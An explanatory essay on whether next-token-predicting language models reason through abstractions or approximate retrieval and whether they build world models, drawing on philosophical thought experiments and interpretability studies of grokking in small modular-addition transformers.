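# Abstraction, reasoning and world models in next-token predictors

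## Next-token prediction and the dispute over what it teaches

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network first trained to estimate what comes next in a stretch of text. A network trained this way is called a next-token predictor. Descendants of such networks now write software and solve open problems in mathematics, and researchers disagree about how they do it. One question is whether reasoning consists of operating on abstractions (representations that leave out whatever differences between cases don't matter for the purpose at hand) or whether looking up stored examples would be enough. The other is whether learning to predict text gives networks internal states that represent what the text is about, such as a person, a street, or the position on a game board.

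### The exercise and its score

A predictor works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to one. Gundersen (2025), in *A History of Large Language Models*, writes the target as the probability of the word at position t given all the words before it. Because the full context is hard to model, the network approximates this probability from a limited number of preceding words. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again.

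*Intuitions on Language Models* (Wei, 2024) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about what Dartmouth students like to do on weekends. A good model would give almost no probability to "aardvark" or "zucchini" and much more to "drink" and "study". Training scores each prediction with a number called the loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "study" and the network had given it a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9 the loss would have been 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.61. Gradient descent then shifts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.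 The average loss on ordinary prose never reaches zero, because people could have written something else. If "study" follows in one case out of four, the network minimizes its average loss by giving it a probability of 0.25.

The loss also measures how much space a token would take up in a compressed file. A loss of 1.39 nats equals 2 bits, so a compression program that used the network's probabilities would need about 2 bits to store that token. Better prediction means a shorter file, and some of the strongest claims about what predictors learn depend on this link.

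Predicting the next word well may require almost any kind of knowledge or skill. Wei's other examples include an arithmetic answer key, where "3 + 8 + 4 =" should be followed by 15 rather than 11, and a short story in which Zuko stands next to Iroh in the kitchen and then leaves, so the next word should be "kitchen" rather than "store". Training uses the same loss for the sum, the story, a Spanish translation and the verdict at the end of a film review.

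### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) follow a single token through one. The network first converts the token into a vector, a list of numbers that holds general information about the token regardless of its neighbours. With this vector alone, the network could do little more than guess from common word pairs, such as "pie" after "apple". The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with two layers. The first, an attention layer, fetches information from earlier positions in the text. If "water", "mud" and "fish" appear shortly before "bank", for example, they shift its vector away from finance and towards rivers. The second, a multi-layer perceptron, processes the vector at its own position. Both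 layers add their results to a running vector, the residual stream, which every later layer reads. After the last block, the network converts this vector into a score for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input at a given layer and position. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Researchers look for internal representations among the activations. A transformer has no memory of a conversation apart from what it can compute from the tokens so far, so it has to reconstruct from the text anything it represents about a story or a game.

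### Training after prediction

Few people now use a pure predictor. After pretraining, the first stage, developers tune the network to follow instructions and suit people's preferences. Since OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025), they have added a further stage of reinforcement learning, which *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes. The network receives a problem, writes a long run of intermediate tokens (the "chain of thought") and then gives an answer. An external program checks the answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make sequences with right answers more probable and sequences with wrong answers less so. Pretraining supplies the correct next token at every step, whereas this stage grades the outcome, and the grade typically doesn't depend on whether the intermediate steps are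 valid.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that companies now seemed to spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, though he was going by what people said on Twitter. Findings about networks trained only to predict tokens may not hold for models that have also been through reinforcement learning. That extra training could build internal structure that prediction alone would not, or damage existing structure. Sutskever wondered whether it makes models too narrowly focused. The mathematical successes of reasoning models are also weak evidence about prediction, because outsiders cannot tell how much each training stage contributed. Still, reinforcement learning may differ less from prediction than its name suggests.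 Kambhampati and colleagues cite an argument that the kind used to train R1 is closely related to ordinary fine-tuning on examples.

### Two questions that come apart

Whether a language model reasons and whether it has internal states about the world are separate questions, though people who credit models with real understanding tend to say yes to both. Suppose a network has learned to continue "All blickets are daxes, all daxes are wugs, so all blickets are" with "wugs", and can complete the same pattern for any three nonsense words. It applies one rule regardless of which words fill the slots, so it is operating on an abstraction. Nothing inside the network has to represent a blicket, because there are no blickets. Someone could therefore hold that reasoning is work on abstractions, and that text predictors do it without internal states about any world beyond the text.

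Wei's kitchen story shows the opposite combination. A network might have an internal state, a pattern of activations, that tracks where Zuko is, and then produce its next word by retrieving whatever followed in the most similar story it had stored. A theorist who thinks that people, too, mostly solve problems by recalling similar cases would call this reasoning, and would therefore answer no about abstractions and yes about internal states. However, a pattern for "in the kitchen" already leaves out most of the story's details, so forming it takes some abstraction. The step from that state to the answer could still use either a rule or a stored case.

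### Who holds what

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known case that next-token predictors form internal states representing the world behind the text. He made it in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world". He said that to compress the statistical correlations in text really well, a network learns a representation of the process that produced the text, including people's hopes and motives, even though it may look as if it learns only the correlations. The better the network predicts, he said, the more detailed this representation becomes. He gave the example of a detective novel that stops just before the culprit's name, where the next word depends on clues from the whole book.

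The experiment Sutskever mentioned was more modest. OpenAI trained a small network of an older design to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a neuron in it that tracked the sentiment of the review. The network had learned to represent sentiment without being trained to detect it, although the tone of a review is as much a property of the text as of the world outside it. Sutskever also said that the training after pretraining teaches the network how to behave but gives it no new knowledge. He said this before developers began to train models at scale on problems with checkable answers, and it may not hold for that kind of training.

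By late 2025 he had added a large reservation. He still described pretraining data as the world as people project it onto text, but he told Patel that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100. A few days later he clarified that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). These remarks are consistent with his 2023 claim, because a network could hold a compressed picture of the world and still apply it badly to new cases.

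Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, thinks that language models answer largely by approximate retrieval from their training data. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he extends this view to reasoning models and places what they do "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching. He thinks the intermediate tokens make a good retrieval more likely, much as mumbling to oneself can jog the memory. His laboratory found in 2025 that replacing correct intermediate steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not harm a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. This is evidence against treating the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. It is weaker evidence for retrieval, because a network that worked out the answer in its activations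 might also be unaffected by changes to the visible text.

Kambhampati does not dispute the results, which include an OpenAI model's solution in May 2026 of the unit distance problem, a well-known open question in geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model "is reasoning like a human would" and that critical findings from Apple in 2025 came from a quirk in models now obsolete. Outsiders can do little to check the first claim, because OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought for that proof and does not publish the raw version. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts that the method works, but she wants right answers for the right reasons, so that people can trust the models in fields where nobody can simply check the result.

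Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the philosopher Jacob Browning argue that a system trained only on language could never come close to human intelligence, even if training went on "until the heat death of the universe" (quoted in Mitchell, 2025, *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*). LeCun has since founded AMI Labs. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the alternative he favours, a network that takes in sights and sounds as well as words, compresses them into a more abstract state and makes its predictions in that state instead of predicting each raw word or pixel. LeCun and Browning could be right about human intelligence even if Sutskever is right about representation, because a text predictor could have internal states for streets and board positions and still fall far short of a human being.

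Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered LeCun and other sceptics in a 2026 talk at Stanford. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against further scaling "quite misguided" and cited a mathematical conjecture that an OpenAI model had disproved, but conceded that models seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need judgement. These remarks address how capable the systems will become but not what happens inside them.

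In the early summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing whether some generative model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Those who took a side were almost evenly divided, with 51% agreeing, close to the 49% or so that respondents had predicted. When the model also had access to images or other non-text data, 67% agreed. The results come from 327 active authors, roughly 5% of those who qualified. In the United States 61% agreed, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the membership of the field's professional association, so a more representative sample might have been less evenly divided. The survey deliberately left "understand" undefined, and it asked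 what some model could do, so respondents did not have to take a view on the models of 2022.

### Why the objective leaves the method open

A common argument holds that because the network learned only to predict the next word, it has only word statistics. Beckmann and Queloz describe the simplest version, on which a language model is a gigantic n-gram model. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows a given short sequence, such as how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a", and calculates probabilities from those counts. Counting can't cover long contexts, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens, and any collection of text contains a tiny fraction of them. When an n-gram model has no counts for a sequence, it uses the counts for a shorter one. A neural network must also handle contexts that were not in its training data, and the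 loss does not specify how.

The loss depends only on the probability a network gives to the token that came next. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the training text therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. One might have stored "3 + 8 + 4 = 15" while the other adds, and the difference would show only on sums that were absent from training. The objective still affects what a network learns. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a network learns a distinction only where it improves predictions, so it will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if that helps it predict what follows, but not otherwise. The objective doesn't determine how the network represents the two bridges or what it does with the representation.

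Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses an analogy with evolution to argue that what a system was trained to do doesn't describe how it thinks. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about neither, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. For a language model, he cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will end, a literal case of next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network encodes quantities such as the number of characters so far along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves, which is nothing like looking up word frequencies in a table. Alexander also suggests that the inside of a language model probably looks like a world-model, but this example gives that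 claim little support, because counting characters is a narrow skill that doesn't require representing anything beyond the text.

Sutskever's claim also needs an argument linking the objective to the method. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reports his argument that a good compressor handling two bodies of data together will exploit the patterns they share. The best possible compressor would find the shortest program that outputs the data, and he argues that large networks trained by gradient descent approximate that ideal. This last step is an empirical claim about what gradient descent finds. A network can lower its loss a long way with memorised passages and rules of thumb, and one cannot tell from the loss alone how much of its success comes from these.

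## Lookup, heuristics and abstraction

A network can correctly continue "47 + 38 =" with 85 without having a general method for adding. Addition is a convenient case for telling the possible methods apart, because the right answer is never in doubt and most people learned the general method at school.

### Five ways to continue a sum

The crudest method is exact lookup. A program keeps a table of questions and answers, finds the entry for 47 + 38 and copies out 85. It can't answer a question that isn't in the table. In *Artificial Addition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a world where all pocket calculators work like this. Experts enter the sums of numbers up to a hundred by hand, and anyone who types "two hundred plus two hundred" gets an error message.

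Nearest-match retrieval always returns an answer. If 47 + 38 is missing, the program returns the answer to the most similar stored question, so the result depends on how it measures similarity. Both "47 + 37" and "47 + 88" differ from "47 + 38" by one character, but the first gives 84 and the second gives 135. 47 + 37 is closer if the program compares the sizes of the numbers, but a programmer who builds in that comparison has already put some arithmetic into the program.

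An n-gram model counts what followed each short run of tokens in its training text, pooling many stored cases. Suppose that every number and every sign is one token, and that the training text contains every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 exactly once. Given "47 + 38 =", a model that uses only the last three tokens predicts from "+ 38 =". Each number from 38 to 137 followed those tokens once, so the model gives the correct answer, 85, a probability of 1%. A model that uses the last four tokens has the whole question, and its counts amount to an exact lookup table.

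A heuristic is a rule that gives the right answer only under limited conditions. One heuristic for addition is to add each column of digits and ignore carries. For 47 + 38, this gives 7 in the tens column and 5 in the units column, or 75. This works whenever the two units digits add up to 9 or less, which is true of 55 of the 100 possible pairs. Someone who tried it only on 42 + 36 and 51 + 23 would think it was correct. On two random twenty-digit numbers, it succeeds about once in 86,000 attempts, because a carry out of any of the nineteen lower columns makes the result wrong.

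Column addition with carrying is a rule that works for whole numbers of any length. To add 47 and 38, one adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8. But on a test containing only sums without carries, the heuristic of ignoring carries would do just as well as the rule, and so would a table that contained those sums.

### What an abstraction leaves out

An abstraction drops whichever differences between cases don't matter for a given purpose. Suppose a system has to compute f(x) for an input x. It uses an abstraction if it computes f(x) as g(φ(x)), where φ turns the input into a representation with less information and g computes the answer from that representation alone. This works only if φ keeps everything that affects the answer, so that any two inputs x and y with φ(x) = φ(y) also have f(x) = f(y).

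If the question is only whether a sum is odd or even, φ can replace each number with "odd" or "even", so that 47 + 38 becomes "odd + even", and g needs just four entries to cover every sum. If the question is the sum itself, φ can drop very little from the input as a whole, perhaps the typeface or the difference between "47" and "forty-seven", because every digit affects the answer. Column addition instead abstracts at each step. In the tens column of 47 + 38, g needs only the 4, the 3 and the carried 1. It doesn't need the other digits, the length of the numbers or the position of the column, so the same operation works for every column of every sum. Yudkowsky makes a related point about real computers, which can add large numbers because they handle them as ordered structures of 32 bits rather than as opaque objects.

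The equation alone is too permissive, because a lookup table satisfies it if φ leaves the input unchanged and g is the table. The n-gram model that looks back three tokens has a φ that discards the 47, so no g could recover the right sum. A useful abstraction merges many cases but keeps what the answer depends on. Abstraction comes in degrees, since it can merge few cases or many.

### The size of a table and the size of a rule

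A complete table for two-digit addition has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, counting numbers from 00 to 99. For twenty-digit numbers, it has 10^20 × 10^20 = 10^40. Column addition needs only a carrying rule and a table of 100 digit sums, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9, however long the numbers are. A trillion different twenty-digit sums are one in 10^28 of the total. If a network trained on that many reliably gets new ones right, it can't be looking up their answers in a stored table.

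Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, builds a thought experiment on this difference. A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. One book has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on through twenty levels. The person goes to the chapter given by the first number, the section given by the second, and so on, then copies out the total. This book would need 10^200 entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Another book is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of digit sums and four short procedures: look up two digits, add a digit to a running total, work down a column, and work through the columns from right to left. Levesque thinks that someone who memorised the giant book still wouldn't be adding, but that someone who memorised the pamphlet would have learned to add, even without having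 heard of addition.

But the pamphlet also contains a table, which anyone following it uses to look up sums such as 7 + 8. Levesque argues that the difference between the pamphlet and the giant book is general competence, not the size of this inner table. One could extend the pamphlet to longer numbers with perhaps one more page, but nobody could extend the giant book. In binary, a 2 × 2 inner table is enough, while a person who works in pairs of digits needs a 100 × 100 table, the same 10,000-entry table that counts as plain lookup when the task is two-digit addition. Levesque even accepts 10^20 entries for pairs of ten-digit numbers, as long as the person uses the table as one step in adding up a longer list. The same stored table can therefore be the whole of a lookup method or a component of a rule, so a researcher who finds one inside a network still has to establish how the network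 uses it.

### Does reasoning refer to abstractions?

Mathematical proof offers the strongest support for the claim that it does. Take the theorem that every even square is divisible by 4. An odd number times itself is odd, so an even square must be the square of an even number n. Because n is even, it equals 2k for some whole number k. Then n² = 4k², which is divisible by 4. The proof covers 36, 144 and squares too long for anyone to write down, and nobody has to inspect any of them. An argument from proofs like this one to reasoning in general needs four premises:

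1. The theorem has infinitely many instances, and no store of examples contains them all.
2. The proof uses a single fact about n, that it is twice a whole number, and would go through unchanged for any n of which this is true.
3. Anyone who follows the proof therefore operates on a representation that keeps this fact and drops everything else about n, which is an abstraction.
4. All reasoning works this way, and anything else is recall.

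The theorem has infinitely many instances, so checking some of them doesn't prove it. The formula n² + n + 41, for example, gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39 and fails at 40, where it gives 41². But a stored copy of the proof is enough to write it out, without a store of all even numbers. A student who has memorised the proof produces the same text as one who worked it out, and this proof probably appears many times in a language model's training data. The generality of the proof therefore doesn't show that the process that produced it was general. Asking for a proof of a related theorem, such as that the cube of every even number is divisible by 8, might show the difference, but only if the student hadn't memorised that one as well.

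The third premise is right that someone who follows the proof with understanding uses an abstraction. But this doesn't separate reasoning from retrieval very sharply, because retrieval by similarity also abstracts. A doctor who recalls an earlier patient with the same symptoms has ignored that patient's name and address, and so has applied a φ. The difference is whether the doctor then copies the treatment that worked for that one patient or applies a principle that holds for everyone with those symptoms.

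The premise that all reasoning works like a proof is the hardest to defend, because people rely on stored cases even in arithmetic. Butterworth and colleagues describe a 1989 model in which people find simple sums in a mental table. The model rests on the finding that the time people take to verify a sum depends most closely on the product of the two numbers, as if 5 + 3 meant searching an area of 5 × 3 cells. Melanie Mitchell (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, writes that people typically think of reasoning as requiring abstraction, so that someone who can reason about addition can solve any addition problem, not only 23 + 37. She also notes that people reason better about familiar situations than unfamiliar ones, but can set the content aside in at least some cases, given time and a reason. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, distinguish deduction,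 which starts from principles, from induction, which goes from known instances to the next one, and point out that people do both. They also count a language model's imitation of written reasoning steps as reasoning, though of a brittle kind.

If induction from cases is reasoning, then only some reasoning needs the kind of abstraction found in proofs. One could still claim that all reasoning needs it by restricting the word "reasoning" to deduction, but that would exclude much of what doctors, lawyers and mechanics do. How far a system's method extends beyond the cases it has encountered matters more than whether we call it reasoning. Mitchell cites researchers who concluded from experiments with GPT-4 and other models that memorisation and reasoning can coexist on a continuum.

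### Block's conversing machine

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that holds a conversation entirely by lookup. Its programmers consider every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour, and record all those in which one side's contributions are sensible throughout. They might keep the machine's personality consistent by writing the replies that one particular person would give. When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed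 replies.

He is arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has this capacity but isn't intelligent, so he concludes that intelligence must depend partly on the processing behind the replies. He allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their internal processing were very different from ours. He also accepts that a machine made by people could be intelligent. If engineers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, whereas a programmer thought of every pun in the stored conversations. But a table that came into being by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as elementary. He says the machine lacks "richness", which he suggests may involve applying abstract principles, but he admits that he cannot say much more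 about it.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build such a machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. He uses an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences in an hour. That makes (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. A vocabulary of 850 words or a tree that stores shared openings only once would save space, but he concedes that such measures only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

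A defender of the behavioural view could require that an intelligent system reply sensibly without needing exponentially more computing resources as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this condition is about internal processing, so adding it concedes his point. He also thinks the condition may be too strict, since human brains might only delay this exponential growth for long enough to get by.

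Levesque, by contrast, argues that once a task is too large for a lookup table, the only way to keep getting it right is to take the inputs apart and operate on the pieces, which for sums means adding. Good behaviour on a large enough task would then be good evidence about the process behind it. This is compatible with Block's argument, because behaviour can be evidence of intelligence without constituting it. Levesque's inference is safest for addition, where a rule has to get every digit right. Conversation allows more mistakes, and Block suggests that a modest store of replies plus some tricks might match people who get bored, misread questions or ramble. The size of a task rules out a complete table but not partial tables and heuristics, which may do well on the few inputs in a test.

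### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's hypothesis about language models is an intermediate position of this kind. Training turns text into numbers that encode, among other things, which pieces of text resemble each other, and the model has no index of documents to search. On Kambhampati's account, as Quanta Magazine reports it, the model uses these similarities to piece together plausible text that resembles its training data. Its training data includes many examples of what the steps of a solution look like, but most of the time the model probably hasn't learned the algorithm behind them. In a post for Communications of the ACM, he compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have revealed a candidate's analytical ability the first time anyone asked it, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied collections of interview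 questions.

The hypothesis makes predictions that the abstraction view doesn't. If a system applies one rule to whatever values a problem contains, its accuracy should depend on the structure of the problem, such as the number of columns in a sum, and not on how common the numbers are. If it retrieves, its accuracy should fall as problems become less like its training examples, even when the rule and the number of steps stay the same. Many of its mistakes should also be correct answers to more familiar problems. A system that applies a rule should also decline gradually as problems get longer. With a 1% chance of a slip in each column, a system using the carry rule would get 82% of twenty-column sums right and 67% of forty-column sums. Kambhampati's account instead suggests a drop at what he calls the inference horizon, the point where the model's training and its ability to follow steps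 run out. Newer models seem to have pushed this point further out, though unevenly.

Some early results were consistent with retrieval. Mitchell reports that several GPT-based models did much better at arithmetic with numbers that were frequent in their training text. On one set of programming challenges, GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten from after, which she attributes to memorisation. However, when OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, it had no existing solution to retrieve, though it may have retrieved familiar steps and combined them in a new way. The smaller the retrieved pieces are, and the more freely the model combines them, the more the process resembles using Levesque's pamphlet, whose reader looks up digit sums and combines them by a procedure. Whether the model has a general procedure for combining the pieces is still disputed.

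Approximate retrieval is also hard to refute unless researchers decide in advance what counts as similar. A training corpus contains something that resembles almost any problem, so a defender could attribute any success to similar training text and any failure to the lack of a close enough match. Kambhampati's group avoided this by giving the objects and actions in planning problems obscure names, which makes the text unfamiliar without changing the problem. A drop in accuracy on the renamed problems still isn't conclusive, because people also do worse on unfamiliar material, and a network might have a general rule but misidentify its inputs.

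In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) defend a similar position, which they call context-directed extrapolation. They think the examples or instructions in a prompt determine which patterns from training the model extends to the new case. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a language model continues with 12, as if the rule were to add the numbers and then add one. They regard this as proof that models do more than produce the most likely next token, which would be 11 after "8 + 3 =". The example is evidence against an n-gram model that looks back only a few tokens, but 12 is the most likely continuation of the whole prompt. The example also doesn't show whether the model computes a + b + 1 or draws on similar puzzles in its training text. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues themselves hold that a test can show that a model applies what it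 has learned to something new only if one can rule out both memory and extrapolation guided by the prompt. Outsiders can rarely do this, because developers often keep training data confidential.

### Description length

Description length measures how far a system has compressed its examples. It is the number of bits needed to state a method, plus the number needed to correct the method's mistakes on the data. For the 10,000 two-digit sums, if the questions are given, only the answers need to be encoded. Each answer is between 0 and 198 and takes about 7.6 bits, so the full table takes about 76,000 bits. The column rule needs 100 digit sums at about 4.2 bits each, plus an assumed 1,000 bits for the carrying procedure. This comes to roughly 1,400 bits, with no mistakes to correct. The heuristic that ignores carries takes slightly fewer bits to state, but needs about one more bit per sum to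 mark whether the answer should go up by 10. It takes around 11,000 bits in total, which is far less than the table but still much more than the rule.

For twenty-digit numbers, each answer takes about 67 bits, but the rule does not get longer. Storing ten answers takes 670 bits, which is less than the rule takes, but at about 21 examples the rule becomes the shorter description. A rule much shorter than the answers it reproduces is unlikely to fit them by luck. There are about 2^6,700 possible lists of answers to 100 such sums, but fewer than 2^1,500 programs as short as the rule, so those programs can reproduce fewer than one in 2^5,000 of the lists. Compression is therefore evidence that a method will also work on new cases from the same source.

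Applying the measure to a language model is harder. Its loss on a body of text gives the number of bits needed to correct its predictions, but leaves out the bits needed to describe the network. The number of parameters sets only an upper limit on the length of that description, because it may be possible to simplify many of them without changing what the network does. With billions of parameters, the limit is far too high to rule out that the network has memorised a great many examples. The measure also has to apply to the mechanism that produces the answers, not just to the answers, because a short program could in principle print the sums of all 10^40 pairs of twenty-digit numbers, and a machine that answered from the printout would still be looking them up.

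## Arithmetic as a test case

Researchers have examined the internals of several networks to find out whether they look up sums or calculate them. The most complete results come from tiny transformers trained on a single operation, while results from full-sized language models are messier.

### Addition around a circle

In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. A 12-hour clock adds modulo 12, so ten o'clock plus three hours is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 was a separate token, so the input contained no digits and nothing to indicate that 57 comes after 56. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, or about 3,800, and tested it on the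 rest.

The network soon answered all the training questions correctly but did badly on unseen ones, as a lookup table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Beckmann and Queloz report that someone discovered it by accident, after going on holiday without stopping a training run they had forgotten about.

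The trained network adds a and b as follows:

1. It turns each number into an angle, wa or wb, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
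4. It does this for several values of k at once and adds up the scores.

To work out 3 + 4 modulo 5, take k = 1, so that each number is a fifth of a turn, or 72°, further round the circle than the last. Then 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. The cosine of the combined angle is (−0.809 × 0.309) − (−0.588 × −0.951) = −0.809, and the other identity gives a sine of 0.588. These belong to 144°, which is two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2. With k = 2, each step is 144° and the same procedure also leads to 2. The scores are:

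| Answer c | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

Using several values of k, or frequencies, matters more for a larger modulus. Modulo 113, k = 1 alone would give the right answer a score of 1 and the number next to it 0.998, a gap that a little noise could erase. The trained network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

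Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When they replaced the network's scores with this sum, the loss on unseen questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part that the sum left out had been slightly harmful. When they deleted the ten directions in activation space that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

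The network is therefore following a rule. It does contain a table, which lists an angle for each of the 113 numbers, but like the digit sums in Levesque's pamphlet, the table is used in a procedure that works for every pair. The rule covers more than three times as many questions as the network trained on. Unlike column addition, it can't extend beyond these numbers, because the network has no token for 113 and its angles fit only one modulus.

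### From memorised answers to a rule

The network changed gradually, even though its accuracy jumped suddenly. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's scores at earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, its success on the training questions didn't depend on them, because it was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it relied on them increasingly, but its results on unseen questions barely changed. Those results improved between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised answers disappeared. The network therefore contained both a partial lookup table and a growing rule for thousands of passes.

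Weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking a network's parameters during training, probably drove the shift from memorised answers to the rule. Once the network answers every training question correctly, the loss has little effect on its parameters, but weight decay keeps pushing it towards the rule, which needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or a similar constraint (known as regularisation), the networks never generalised on this task. With enough training data, performance on the training questions and new ones improved together, without a delay.

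If the rule is the shorter description of the data, the network should also become simpler as it generalises. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured this by compressing networks trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. They rounded the parameters and simplified the layers as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed size rose while the networks memorised and fell as they generalised. Networks trained without regularisation stayed large and never generalised. The rounding was essential because raw parameter files are mostly random noise from training, and their compressed size hardly changed.

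These results fit the idea that generalising means finding a shorter description, but they don't show that simplicity causes generalisation. DeMoss and colleagues used a training method that directly penalised one kind of complexity in the layers, so the method itself caused some of the fall in complexity. They also used the compressed sizes to calculate an upper limit on how many errors a network can make on new questions, but even the simplest networks were too large for the formula to guarantee anything.

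### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks learn the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59. They call the method above the Clock. It has to multiply values computed from a by values computed from b, which an attention layer can do. When they held the attention constant across inputs, the network still placed the numbers on circles but used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

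The Pizza algorithm uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. Modulo 5, the pairs 1 + 1, 0 + 2 and 3 + 4 all give 2. On a circle with steps of 72°, their midpoints lie on one line through the centre, with the midpoint of 3 and 4 on the opposite side from the other two. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the sum by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The score for a possible answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. When the researchers isolated a single circle, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

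The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network got 32.8% of questions right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Pizza on one circle is therefore a heuristic, but several heuristics that fail on different pairs of numbers can together come close to a rule.

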